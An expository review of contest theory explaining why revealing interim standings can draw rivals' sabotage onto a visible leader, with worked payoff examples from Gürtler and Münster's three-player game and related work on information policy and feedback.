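# Disclosing interim progress and the risk of drawing sabotage onto a revealed leader

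## Contests, sabotage and interim standings

A contest, or tournament, is a competition in which rivals spend effort they cannot recover and the best relative performance wins a prize. Examples include promotion races inside firms, patent races, election campaigns, wars and most sports. Many contests have several stages, and before the last stage somebody may know the interim standings, meaning who is ahead and by how much. Disclosing the standings can motivate contestants, but those who are behind can also use them to choose whom to sabotage.

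Labour economists first studied that danger by asking what employees do to one another when their pay depends on rank. Economists have since applied the same models to lobbying, war and technology races. For instance, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats AI laboratories as contestants for commercial leadership.

### Sabotage, theft and pursuit

A contestant can improve its rank by raising its own performance through productive effort or by lowering a rival's through sabotage. Both are costly. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) gives the usual definition of sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output ...". Most later work applies the idea beyond the workplace. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys the field and collects examples from many settings. In the 1890s, the National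 Cash Register Company sent men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Male satin bowerbirds wreck the decorated bowers that other males use to attract mates. In both cases, the saboteur spends time and energy and gains only a weaker rival. That expected gain distinguishes sabotage from punishment and spite, which people may inflict even when they have nothing to win.

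Chowdhury and Gürtler also count stealing a rival's information as sabotage, citing the Watergate break-in. It is clearer to treat theft separately, because a thief who copies a design improves their own performance without making the victim's design worse. A thief therefore gains most by targeting a rival who has something worth copying, whereas a saboteur gains most by targeting whoever is keeping them from the prize. These are often the same rival, and one break-in can serve both purposes, but a victim would guard against theft and sabotage differently.

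Pursuit is a rival's decision to speed up its own research after learning that another is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory whose competitor may bring forward its next investment if it infers that the laboratory has reached a milestone. Unlike sabotage, pursuit is productive effort, and it hurts the leader's chances without interfering with the leader's work. It makes sense only against a contestable lead, one that rivals can still overturn. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the competitor from investing.

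### What a contestant weighs

Chowdhury and Gürtler write a contestant's expected payoff in a form that most of the literature shares:

payoff = w₂ + p(e, s) · Δw − c(e, s)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, the least a contestant can receive. The prize spread, Δw, is the winner's prize minus the loser's. The probability of winning, p, depends on every contestant's productive effort e and sabotage s. The last term, c, is the cost of the contestant's own effort and sabotage, including the effort of hiding the sabotage and the punishment if it is discovered. Of the prize terms, only the spread affects behaviour, so a firm that pays the winner 100 and the losers 40 gives its staff the same incentive to compete as one that pays the winner 60 and the losers nothing.

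How much sabotage is worth committing against a particular rival? A contestant who sabotages at all should go on until

(∂p/∂s) · Δw = ∂c/∂s

where s now stands for sabotage against that one rival. The term ∂p/∂s is the extra chance of winning that one more small unit of sabotage buys. Multiplying it by the prize spread turns that chance into money. On the right is the cost of the same small unit. While the left side is larger, more sabotage pays; once the right side is larger, the contestant has gone too far.

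Each term suggests a remedy. Lazear proposed compressing pay, since a smaller spread makes each percentage point of winning probability gained through sabotage worth less. But productive effort obeys a condition of the same form, so it falls too. Penalties raise the cost of sabotage without changing the prize. Judo provides evidence from the opposite change, since the number of obstructive fouls rose after a 2009 rule let fighters commit one without penalty. Information affects the remaining term, ∂p/∂s, because contestants have to estimate how much sabotaging a given rival would help, and that estimate depends on the current standings.

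*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) describes a laboratory contest in which three agents compete for one winner's prize. An agent's output is its effort, minus the sabotage of the other two, plus a random number between −60 and +60. Effort of e costs e²/70 and sabotage of s costs s²/20, so sabotage costs more than the same amount of effort. When all three agents behave alike, one more unit of either raises an agent's chance of winning by 1/120. If Δw is the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, setting Δw/120 equal to the marginal cost of each activity gives effort of 7Δw/24 and sabotage of Δw/12.

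With a spread of 120, each agent puts in 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Its two rivals' sabotage cancels 20 of its 35 units of effort, and its chance of winning is still one in three, the same as if nobody had sabotaged anyone. The student subjects did raise both effort and sabotage as the spread widened. They also sabotaged less when the instructions used the word "sabotage" and described the setting as a workplace. This wording didn't change the payments, so something besides money must also deter people from sabotage.

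### Why saboteurs aim at the strongest rival

In that experiment, one act of sabotage hits both rivals at once, so nobody has to choose a victim. Saboteurs usually do have to choose, and when three or more contestants compete for a single prize, they tend to target the strongest rival.

The argument is simplest in an extreme case, where a contestant is sure that one rival, A, will outperform all the others. Beating A then means winning, and damaging anyone else changes nothing, so the contestant directs all sabotage at A. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves a general version in which luck gives everyone some chance of winning. He reasons that sabotaging a rival helps only if the saboteur also beats everyone else.

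Suppose contestant C must beat both A and B to win, and has independent chances of 30 per cent against A and 60 per cent against B. C then wins with probability 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. If one act of sabotage can raise either chance by five percentage points, using it on A raises C's probability of winning to 0.35 × 0.6, or 21 per cent, while using it on B raises it to 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5 per cent. Sabotaging the stronger rival gains C twice as much because C was already likely to beat the weaker one. In practice, sabotage may not raise both chances equally, but Münster shows that targeting the stronger rival still gains more under a condition on the distribution of luck that most commonly used distributions meet.

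Münster finds that contestants of different ability all have the same chance of winning when sabotage reduces output one for one, its cost depends only on the total, and every contestant sabotages every rival. In one of his examples, one of three contestants faces costs up to two and a half times those of the other two, yet each wins a third of the time, provided luck plays a large enough part. The ablest contestant may then do better to stay out of the contest.

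The rule that abler contestants draw more sabotage is most reliable when individuals compete for a single prize. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that abler members of an organisation draw more attacks. In Chen's model, though, the harm from one more act of sabotage depends on how much the victim is already suffering, and Münster points out that the contestant with the highest expected output is then not always the one who suffers most. According to *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, offering several prizes redirects sabotage toward weaker opponents. If everyone but the last gets a prize, for example, contestants only need to avoid finishing last, so they gain more by sabotaging someone near the bottom. In contests between teams, attacking the other side's weakest member can be worthwhile if that is where a little damage hurts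 the team most.

### When there are only two

With only two contestants, each has just one rival to sabotage, so information about the standings can change how much each sabotages but not whom.

Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, sets out a two-player model in which the winner depends on the gap between the players' totals of effort plus sabotage, and on the difference in their luck. An extra unit of sabotage is most likely to change the result when that gap is near zero, at least if luck follows a bell curve. News that the race is close therefore makes sabotage more attractive, while news of a wide gap makes it less so. Consistent with this, Chowdhury and Gürtler report that sendings-off in Spanish football become less likely as the goal difference grows. Amegashie's model also treats effort and sabotage as equally hard to produce and equally effective, so each player settles on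 a total of the two, and any increase in sabotage reduces productive effort by the same amount.

Strength can still matter in a contest between two rivals. In 1,422 judo fights that Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues studied, weaker fighters committed more obstructive fouls, and better fighters suffered more of them. One explanation, which other researchers developed for football, is that a weaker side gains less from honest effort and so turns to sabotage. This mechanism is separate from the choice of target and would operate even in a race between only two AI projects or two states.

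### Leaving it to someone else

A contestant who works harder keeps the whole benefit, while one who sabotages a rival shares it with everyone else still in the race. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. It is a public good among the contestants other than the victim, since all of them gain no matter who carries it out, and each would rather someone else did it.

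Suppose an attack takes ten percentage points off the leader's chance of winning, and the other contestants share them equally. With three contestants, the saboteur and the one bystander each gain five points. With eleven, the saboteur gains only one, although the effort and the risk of punishment are the same. A leader with many rivals therefore has more potential attackers, but each has less reason to act, and beyond some number of rivals sabotage may not be worthwhile for anyone.

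The logic is sound, but Chowdhury and Gürtler found little evidence on it. In one experiment the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, but each act of sabotage harmed every opponent, so no one could gain by leaving it to others. The argument assumes that rivals act separately. If they can agree to share the burden of an attack, having many rivals protects the leader much less.

### Who controls the standings

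The contestants in Münster's model know one another well, as colleagues in the same office might, so each can identify the most dangerous rival without help. In many other contests, people cannot do this, particularly when everyone starts level and a lead emerges only along the way, as in the two-round model in Gürtler and Münster's *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*. What contestants know then depends on the information policy, which is a rule for what to show about the interim standings, to whom and when.

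An organiser who ranks others may decide whether to disclose interim standings. An employer, for example, decides whether to circulate sales figures halfway through the year, and usually cares more about total output than about which employee wins. Experimenters can also make this decision. In some rounds of the experiment in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), they told each of two bidders whether the opponent's first-stage bid was higher or lower than their own.

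A contestant that privately knows its own progress is in a different position because it wants to win. Ding's laboratory is one such contestant. It cannot control what its competitor reveals, and the competitor knows that anything the laboratory discloses about itself also serves the laboratory's own interests.

Outside observers, such as election pollsters, trade journalists or an intelligence service watching a foreign laboratory, may also publish interim standings. Their reasons may be unrelated to the contest, and neither the organiser nor the leader can necessarily stop them.

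The first two depend heavily on commitment, the ability to fix an information policy in advance and keep to it once the results are known. An employer may promise in January to publish the mid-year ranking, then see in June that one person is far ahead and prefer not to publish it. If the staff expect this, they will put little trust in the promise and start to draw conclusions from silence.

A posterior belief is the probability that someone assigns to a claim after taking account of what others said or withheld. Suppose half of all projects are advanced, and that 80 per cent of the advanced ones announce their progress, while 20 per cent of the others make a similar announcement. Only one in five silent projects is then advanced, so an observer who began at 50 per cent should drop to 20 per cent on hearing nothing. If advanced projects were less likely than the others to make an announcement,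 silence would raise the observer's belief instead.

What a contestant reveals depends on how rivals will interpret it, and their interpretation depends on what they think contestants in each position would reveal. Economists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and this rules out a policy of secrecy that works only while nobody notices it.

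Leaders, trailing rivals, organisers and outsiders have different interests in whether interim standings are disclosed. Disclosure may hurt the leader while helping the rivals who trail. The organiser may gain effort in one stage and lose output to sabotage in the next. Outsiders usually lose when sabotage destroys useful work, although Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that society can gain when fear of sabotage discourages wasteful effort, such as much lobbying.

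## How visible standings turn sabotage against the leader

Contestants who start level have no reason to single out one rival for sabotage, but they gain one when a first round produces a leader everyone can see. Gürtler and Münster built a small game to work out how this affects the leader and contestants who are considering trying to take the lead.

Three players compete for one prize over two rounds. In each round, a player can work to move one step forward, sabotage only one rival to move that rival one step back, do both, or do neither. Between rounds, all the players see each other's positions. Whoever is furthest ahead after round two wins, and a lottery settles ties.

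Work is free in this game, and players work unless it would leave them worse off. Free work is an unrealistic assumption but a useful one, because any reluctance to work must then come from fear of what rivals will do. Each act of sabotage costs k, which must be less than an eighteenth of the prize. The figures below use a prize of 180 and a k of 9.

### The last round

The value of a first-round lead depends on what happens in the second round, so the analysis must start there. No round follows the second, so working can only help a player, and all three work. Their steps forward cancel out, so sabotage decides the result.

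If a leader is one step ahead of two level rivals in a contest for a prize of 180, the leader wins unless a rival attacks. One attack pulls the leader back level, which gives each player a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 60. A second attack puts the leader a step behind both rivals, who then have an even chance each, worth 90. The first attack therefore raises each rival's expected winnings from 0 to 60, and the second raises them from 60 to 90. An attack costs the attacker only 9, so both rivals attack. The leader could attack one of them in return, but the other would still finish ahead, so the leader doesn't spend the 9 and ends up with nothing. Each rival expects 90 − 9 = 81.

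Both rivals have reason to sabotage this leader, even though, as Konrad points out, saboteurs would rather leave the job to someone else. With only two rivals and sabotage that takes little effort, a second attack is worthwhile even when the first is certain.

With a lead of two steps, the same two attacks only bring the leader level with the rivals. The leader can knock one rival down and share first place with the other, which gives it an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 90 − 9 = 81. Each rival has one chance in four of winning and expects 45 − 9 = 36. With a lead of three steps, the leader would still be ahead after two attacks, so nobody attacks and the leader collects the full 180.

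If all three are level, each sabotages a different rival, in a circle. All three fall back a step, and each expects 60 − 9 = 51. Nobody gains by dropping out, because the rival they spared would finish a step ahead of everyone else.

Gürtler and Münster give an equilibrium for each possible arrangement of the three players. The payoffs below are net of the cost of sabotage in round two.

| Positions after round one | First | Second | Third |
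| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All level | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Two level in front, third one step behind | 36 | 36 | 81 |
| Two level in front, third two or more steps behind | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Leader one step ahead of two level rivals | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Leader, second and third one step apart | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Leader one step ahead of second, third two or more steps further back | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader two steps ahead of two level rivals | 81 | 36 | 36 |
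| Leader two steps ahead of second, third further back | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader three or more steps ahead | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Against two rivals who are level with each other, a player's payoff is 51 with no lead, 0 with a one-step lead, 81 with a two-step lead and 180 with a three-step lead. A one-step lead is worse than none because it makes the leader the obvious target while the rivals can still erase it.

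The value of a lead also depends on how far back the third player is. A one-step lead is worth nothing when the two rivals are level with each other, 51 when the third player is one step behind the second, and 171 when the third player is at least two steps behind the second. In that last case, the third player has given up, and the leader can guarantee a win by spending 9 on sabotaging the only remaining rival. A leader is worst off with a narrow lead over two rivals who can both still gain from sabotaging the leader.

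Whether rivals can contest a two-step lead also depends partly on whether they can count on each other. Gürtler and Münster mention another equilibrium for the two-step lead over level rivals, in which nobody sabotages and the leader takes the full 180. A single attack would leave the leader one step ahead, so neither rival gains by attacking alone. If both attacked while the leader did nothing, all three would finish level and each attacker would expect 51 instead of nothing. Gürtler and Münster set this equilibrium aside because it would not survive an agreement between the two rivals.

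### Why nobody works in round one

Suppose that all three players start level, and that one of them expects the other two to do nothing in the first round. Doing nothing as well leaves everyone level and is worth 51. The player has three alternatives:

- Working, without sabotage, gives a one-step lead over two level rivals. That is worth 0.
- Sabotaging one rival, without working, leaves the player level in front with the other rival, and the victim a step behind. That position is worth 36, and the sabotage has already cost 9, so the player gets 27.
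- Working and sabotaging together spaces the three players one step apart. That position is worth 51, and after the first-round sabotage the player gets 42.

All three are worse than doing nothing, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody works in the first round, even though work is free.

A player who is level with both rivals would like to jump straight to a safe three-step lead, but one round of work and sabotage puts a player at most one step ahead of both. Anyone aiming for a safe lead must therefore first get through the second round with an unsafe one, and there are only two rounds.

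Sabotage hurts an employer running the contest much more than it hurts the players. If sabotage were impossible, all three players would work in both rounds and tie, making six steps of progress in total and earning an expected 60 each. With sabotage, they take three steps forward in round two but knock each other back by three, so they finish where they started. Each player is 9 worse off, while the employer loses the entire output.

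Contestants may do more than idle if being sabotaged also hurts them psychologically. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a later model by Gürtler and Münster in which such contestants may help their rivals in the early rounds, or even sabotage themselves, to avoid standing out later.

Gürtler and Münster also prove a version of the result for three or more players and two or more stages. In this version, effort and sabotage can take any size instead of coming in whole steps, effort is no longer free, and luck affects each player's final output. They assume that in the last stage nobody is out of reach and every player sabotages every other player to some extent. They also assume that each player's cost of sabotage depends only on the total amount that player does.

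Under those assumptions, all players must have the same chance of winning by the end, just as in Münster's one-stage contest. If A were more likely to win than B, C could improve its own chances by shifting some sabotage from B to A, without increasing its total sabotage. C would keep doing this until A and B were equally likely to win. An early lead therefore doesn't raise a player's probability of winning. It also doesn't reduce the effort or total sabotage that the player will choose in the last stage. Since players gain nothing from early work, nobody does any until the final stage.

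In the version where work takes no effort, players avoid a lead only if it would harm them, but in the version where work does take effort, they avoid a lead that is merely worthless. The general version also holds in every equilibrium that meets its assumptions, which is a stronger claim than Gürtler and Münster can make for the three-player game. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can build a safe lead. Taken literally, it implies that a sales force will do nothing until the last stretch of the year. Real sales forces behave differently, most likely because some early leads do last. Gürtler and Münster suggest studying contests in which a safe lead is possible but takes a lot of effort to build.

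### The equilibrium with full early effort

Gürtler and Münster prove that the three-player game also has an equilibrium in which everyone works in round one and nobody sabotages until round two. It exists because an attack on one player helps both of the others, so the players can divide the attacks among themselves in several ways, each of which can be an equilibrium.

When A and B are both one step ahead of C, the table has A and B attacking each other while C attacks one of them at random. This gives C an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 81. Another possibility is that C attacks A, A attacks B, and B picks a victim at random. B then has the even chance and expects 81, while A and C expect 36 each. In both cases, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

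This matters a great deal to a player deciding whether to work in round one when the other two will. A player who idles would become C. If C can expect 81, idling beats the 51 from staying level, so the three players won't all work in round one. If C can expect only 36, working is better. Gürtler and Münster show that suitable expectations of this kind can also rule out the other departures from full effort.

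They nevertheless consider this equilibrium less plausible than the idle one, because when one rival is visibly ahead of another, the leader is the focal target, the one players would settle on without discussion. Attacking the rival who is behind makes sense only for a player who is fairly confident that the others' attacks will cancel the leader's advantage. Because sabotage takes little effort, attacking the leader is also better than doing nothing, unless the player is already nearly sure of winning or losing. If players must attack whoever is ahead, the equilibrium with full early effort disappears.

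This argument is sensible, but it concerns how people are likely to coordinate, which the mathematics of the game does not settle. Economists have since run experiments on this question. The answer matters to an employer, because three steps of first-round work depend on it, but not to the players, who each expect 51 in both equilibria.

### What the result depends on

Gürtler and Münster name four assumptions behind their result that contestants do no work in the first round. One is that there is a single prize. They contrast this with the policy, favoured by former General Electric chief executive Jack Welch, of dismissing the worst performers. Under that policy, saboteurs target stragglers, so front-runners can work hard without attracting sabotage.

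There must also be at least three players. With only two, the leader faces a single attacker, and Gürtler and Münster find that both players work and sabotage in both rounds.

The third assumption is that no one can gain an unbeatable lead in the first round. If one round of work moved a player three steps forward, anyone who worked while the others idled would be certain to win, and the idle equilibrium would disappear. The easier and more effective sabotage is, the larger a lead must be to be safe. A lead that is safe with one round left may be unsafe with five, because rivals have more time to undo it.

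Finally, the players have to see the ranking after round one. Otherwise they couldn't target the leader and would have a reason to work early.

### Knocking out the underdog

Visible standings do not always draw sabotage onto the leader. In Gürtler and Münster's second main result, two players start one step ahead of the third, and the third player is the main target of sabotage in round one.

The second row of the table shows why. If everyone works and nobody sabotages in round one, the gaps stay the same, leaving two leaders and an underdog one step behind for the last round. The leaders then attack each other and expect 36 each, while the underdog expects 81. If either leader instead sabotages the underdog in round one, the underdog falls another step behind and is out of the contest, and the leaders expect 81 each. That one act of sabotage costs 9 and raises each leader's expected payoff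 from the last round by 45.

Each leader would prefer that the other sabotage the underdog. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster describe, neither can rely on that, so each sabotages the underdog with a probability of about 90 per cent. The underdog sabotages each leader with a probability of about 8 per cent. On average, sabotage in the first round sets the underdog back 1.8 steps and each leader less than a tenth of a step. At the start of the game, the expected payoff is about 72 for each leader and less than 1 for the underdog.

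Being one step behind two leaders is thus worth 81 with one round left and almost nothing with two. With one round left, the leaders are too busy with each other to deal with the player behind them, but with two left, they can anticipate this and have time to prevent it. Players sabotage whoever looks most dangerous for the rest of the contest, who may not be the current leader.

Amegashie and Runkel, as summarised by Chowdhury and Gürtler, found another exception to the usual choice of target in a four-person knockout contest. The ablest player may help the weaker contestant in the other semifinal to improve the odds of an easier final. This harms the stronger contestant in that semifinal, whom the ablest player has not yet faced.

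### Hiding ability rather than position

In Gürtler and Münster's game, all players know each other's abilities, and rivals sabotage the leader because the lead itself makes the prize harder for them to win. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2012) studies a different danger, which can arise with only two players: a rival can infer from a contestant's early success how strong that contestant will be later.

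Two employees compete in two periods, with a prize for the better performance in each. Each employee is either able or less able, and is the only one who knows which. In each period they can work, sabotage the other or do nothing. They see how productive the other has been, but not how hard the other tried. An able employee who does nothing is exactly as productive as a less able one who works, so able employees can hide their ability by doing nothing. The employer sees only a noisy measure of output.

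An example with invented numbers that fit Ishida's assumptions shows why ability attracts sabotage. Suppose an able employee produces 10 when working and 5 when idle, a less able one produces 5 and 2, and sabotage cancels the victim's effort. A less able employee who does nothing against an able, working rival is behind by 8. Working narrows the gap to 5, while sabotage narrows it to 3 by reducing the rival's output to 5. Against an equally less able rival who is working, work and sabotage both close the gap completely, and work is easier. So the less able employee works against an equal and sabotages a superior, provided that sabotage is not too much harder than work.

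If both employees worked in the first period, their output would reveal who was able, and an able employee with a less able colleague would face sabotage in the second. Ishida proves that under these conditions no pair of prizes can get both employees to work in both periods whatever their abilities. He compares the problem to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back so that their employer won't expect more of them later, though in his model a colleague uses the information instead of the employer.

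The employer has two ways to prevent the sabotage. Under what Ishida calls a fast track, most of the prize money goes to the winner of the first period. Everyone works in that period, and too little is left at stake in the second to make sabotage worthwhile, but the less able employees then give up. Under late selection, most of the money comes in the second period, so able employees idle in the first to protect their chances later, while the less able work throughout. Ishida expects the fast track to suit industries such as software and entertainment, where a few people's best work matters most, and late selection to suit car and electronics manufacturing, where every step has to be done well.

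Late selection works only if able employees are uncommon. When a colleague is probably able, a less able employee will sabotage them on suspicion alone. An able employee then gains nothing by slacking to hide their ability, because concealment can keep rivals from becoming more suspicious but can't reduce the suspicion they already have.

No sabotage takes place under either scheme, but the employer still loses somebody's work because sabotage is possible. An organisation may therefore have no recorded sabotage because its best people have learned not to stand out, and counting incidents would not measure this loss.

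### When to punish

An organiser can counter sabotage by changing the timing of the prizes or by punishing saboteurs. *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Klunover, 2023) adds punishment to Gürtler and Münster's three-player game. The organiser can punish only one saboteur, and only in one round, so must choose when to act.

Klunover concludes that the organiser should wait until the second round to punish sabotage, even if the organiser could punish more than one player in the first. The practical advice is for a manager with limited authority to overlook sabotage among people early in their careers and punish it among those close to promotion.

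That policy fits the structure of the game because second-round sabotage destroys work in that round, and the prospect of it also stops people from working in the first. If the threat of punishment removed one of the two attacks on a player with a one-step lead, the player would lose only the lead and keep at least a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 60, instead of none. Taking the lead would then no longer be a mistake. However, the organiser would have to tolerate early attacks, including the kind that two front-runners use to eliminate an underdog.

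*When sabotage fails* (Klunover, 2021) analyses a four-player knockout tournament in which some players are willing to sabotage and others are not. Under certain conditions, the players who refuse to sabotage are more likely to win, even without an organiser to punish saboteurs.

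## What changes when the standings are hidden

An early lead attracts sabotage only if rivals can see it. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) treat such sabotage as a further deterrent to working hard early in a contest. They show that an organiser can remove this deterrent by concealing interim results. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that concealment may be the most important policy against sabotage, because many of the problems sabotage causes arise only when contestants can observe each other's talent or past performance.

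Hiding the standings makes sabotage less useful, because a contestant who has to guess who is leading will often target the wrong rival. Unlike Lazear's remedy of compressing pay, it does not change the prizes.

### The three-player game without a ranking

Gürtler and Münster solved their three-player game for players who see the ranking after round one. The calculations below, which are not theirs, keep the same rules, with a prize of 180 and a cost of 9 for each act of sabotage, but assume the ranking stays hidden until the end.

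Suppose first that sabotage is possible only in round two. Rivals can't see a player move a step ahead by working in round one, so they can't react to it. Work is free and can no longer hurt the player who does it, so all three players work in both rounds. In round two they also sabotage one another in a circle, so each player takes two steps forward and one back. Each player's expected payoff is 60 − 9 = 51.

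Nobody gains by departing from this plan. Skipping work in round one would leave a player a step behind at the finish, and skipping the sabotage would let the spared rival finish a step ahead. The players don't need to agree on a circle, because picking victims at random is also an equilibrium, with the same expected payoff of 51.

Hiding the standings eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone idles in round one. If two players idled and the third secretly worked, the third would still be a step ahead after a circle of attacks in round two, and would collect 180 − 9 = 171.

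The result changes if players can also sabotage unseen in round one. The circle of one attack each is then no longer stable. A player who spends another 9 to attack their other rival pushes that rival out of the tie for first and shares first place with the remaining one, which raises the player's expected winnings from 60 to 90. In one equilibrium, each player attacks one rival in round one and the other in round two. Everyone takes two steps forward and two back, and each expects 60 − 18 = 42. A player who skipped an attack would let a rival finish ahead.

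| | Standings visible, nobody works early | Standings hidden, sabotage in round two only | Standings hidden, sabotage in both rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts of work | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Acts of sabotage | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Net steps forward | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected payoff per player | 51 | 51 | 42 |

In the middle column, only the employer benefits from secrecy. The game with visible standings also had an equilibrium with full early effort and the same three net steps, but Gürtler and Münster thought it less plausible than the idle one. Hiding the standings gives the employer that outcome without relying on the players to coordinate on it.

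In the last column, hiding the ranking makes the contestants worse off without benefiting the employer. When everyone can see the ranking, early sabotage is as unattractive as early work, because both worsen a contestant's position in round two. Hiding the ranking removes the deterrent to both. It therefore helps only if something else limits early sabotage, such as supervision or a first round in which contestants can't yet reach each other's work.

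When standings are hidden, an organiser who can police only one round can choose either, because players learn nothing between rounds and so don't care when an attack takes place. Klunover advised saving punishment for the second round when standings are visible.

An organiser can hide the standings and still make sabotage public. Chowdhury and Gürtler argue that sabotage should be publicly observable, because the threat of retaliation deters saboteurs only if victims can find out who attacked them. The two aims conflict to some extent, though, because publishing every attack also reveals how far each victim has fallen back.

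### Feedback and effort when nobody can sabotage

Hiding the standings may reduce effort, since feedback can motivate contestants. Economists who study interim feedback usually leave sabotage out and ask which information policy draws the most effort.

Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, considers two agents who compete over two stages for a fixed prize. An agent's score in each stage is effort plus luck, and the higher total wins. Only the organiser sees the gap between the agents after stage one. Before the contest starts, the organiser commits to a rule for disclosing that gap fully, partly or not at all.

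In stage two, each agent works until the marginal cost of effort equals the extra chance of winning that a little more effort buys:

c′(a) = E[φ(x) | announcement]

Effort in stage two is a, and its marginal cost is c′(a). The gap after stage one is x, and φ(x) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning at that gap, per unit of effort. The prize is worth 1, so agents who see the gap work until c′(a) = φ(x). If luck follows a bell curve, φ(x) is large in a close race and small in a lopsided one, so these agents work hard in close races and little in lopsided ones. Agents who don't see the gap work at the same moderate rate in every contest.

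The marginal benefit of effort, averaged over all announcements, is the same under every policy, so the average marginal cost of effort is the same too. Average effort can still differ. Suppose a little more effort is worth 9 units in a close race and 1 in a lopsided one, and the two are equally likely. Agents who can't tell which kind of race they are in act as if more effort were worth 5 units.

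- If marginal cost equals effort, informed agents choose 9 or 1, which averages 5. Uninformed agents also choose 5.
- If marginal cost equals the square of effort, informed agents choose 3 or 1, which averages 2. Uninformed agents choose about 2.24, so hiding the gap gets more out of them.
- If marginal cost equals the square root of effort, informed agents choose 81 or 1, which averages 41. Uninformed agents choose only 25, so showing the gap is better.

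Aoyagi proves the general rule for equilibria in which both agents behave alike. Revealing nothing is best when marginal cost is convex (rising ever more steeply), and revealing everything is best when it is concave (flattening out). Each policy is worst in the other case. Stage-one effort is the same under any policy, because an announcement rule that gave one agent more reason to work early would give the other less.

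Klein and Schmutzler, in *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments*, likewise conclude that the choice between revealing and hiding the standings depends only on the cost of effort, even when the organiser also decides how to split the prize money over two periods. But Aoyagi notes that economists have not agreed on which way effort-cost curves bend, so the rule is hard to apply.

If sabotage in this two-person contest only lowers the rival's score, an extra unit of it shifts the gap as far as an extra unit of effort. Contestants then sabotage until its marginal cost also equals E[φ(x) | announcement]. If both costs are quadratic, as in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, disclosure changes neither average effort nor average sabotage. Disclosure looks best when the marginal cost of effort is concave and that of sabotage is convex. The marginal cost of sabotage might be convex if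 small acts are easy to hide but the risk of discovery then rises quickly.

With three or more contestants, the organiser can no longer ignore how disclosure affects stage one. Several rivals attack a visible leader, so disclosure reduces early effort even in cases where under Aoyagi's rule the organiser should disclose. The organiser has to weigh that loss against whatever effort disclosure adds in the last stage.

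### When feedback teaches contestants how good they are

Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, assumes that contestants differ in ability and that none of them knows their own. If ability adds to output, Aoyagi's rule still holds. If ability multiplies the value of effort, there is a new argument for disclosure, because contestants who learn they are able have good reason to work harder.

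Suppose two workers have abilities of 1 and 3, but each thinks their ability is 2 and chooses effort equal to that estimate. Without feedback, both choose an effort of 2, and their combined output is 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. If feedback taught them their exact abilities, they would choose 1 and 3, and output would be 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. Total effort is the same, but more of it comes from the more able worker. Ederer weighs this gain against what he calls the evaluation effect, in which feedback that reveals a lopsided contest makes both sides reduce their effort.

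Ederer also finds that the prospect of feedback can raise effort before anyone receives it. Contestants work harder early on to appear able, because a rival who thinks their opponent is able becomes discouraged and works less.

Sabotage can reverse the incentive to look strong. Looking strong discourages a rival who can only work, but it provokes one who can sabotage, which is why able employees in Ishida's model hide their ability. The discouraged contestant also has the least to gain from honest effort, so public feedback would identify the strongest contestant to the people most tempted to attack.

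An organiser might keep some of the benefit by privately telling each contestant how they have done. Ederer mentions this possibility but doesn't model it. Aoyagi explains that private messages are hard to analyse because contestants would hold different information and so choose different levels of effort. With three or more contestants, someone who hears only that they did badly can guess that a rival is ahead, but not which one.

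### Revealing some results and not others

A firm can choose a policy between full disclosure and complete secrecy. Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011), in *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, find that a firm does best to disclose interim results only if all workers have performed poorly. The firm has to compromise because policies that raise effort in the final stage may lower it earlier on.

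Their rule suits a contest with several saboteurs, although it was not designed to prevent sabotage. An announcement that everyone has failed identifies no leader, and silence reveals only that at least one contestant has succeeded. Suppose that each of three contestants had an even chance of success, and one who knows they failed hears no announcement. Each of the other two then has a two-in-three chance of having succeeded and being worth attacking. With only two contestants, the one who failed could infer from silence that the other had succeeded. Announcing that both have failed is also riskier with two contestants, since Amegashie's model implies that a close race encourages sabotage.

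In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues arrive at a similar design for contests in which the organiser can observe only whether someone has succeeded. Contestants always know about their own successes. At the end of each fixed-length cycle, the contest stops if anyone has succeeded, and the successful contestants share the prize equally. Otherwise, the organiser announces that nobody has succeeded yet, and a new cycle begins. The organiser therefore never reveals a leader while the prize can still be won.

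Other partial disclosure policies look worse once sabotage is possible. Aoyagi shows that when marginal cost in a contest is first convex and then concave, revealing only narrow leads draws more effort than revealing every lead. With sabotage, however, that policy would expose exactly the leaders whom rivals can still bring down. To protect leaders, an organiser would instead announce only leads that are out of reach, but that would also remove any reason to keep working.

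The organiser can also choose when to disclose. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (2018) analyses a single progress report and finds that total effort is either highest or lowest at one particular release date, which always falls more than halfway through the contest. Releasing the report at any time lowers the contestants' expected utility. The possibility of sabotage strengthens the case for a late report, because rivals then have less time to act on what they learn.

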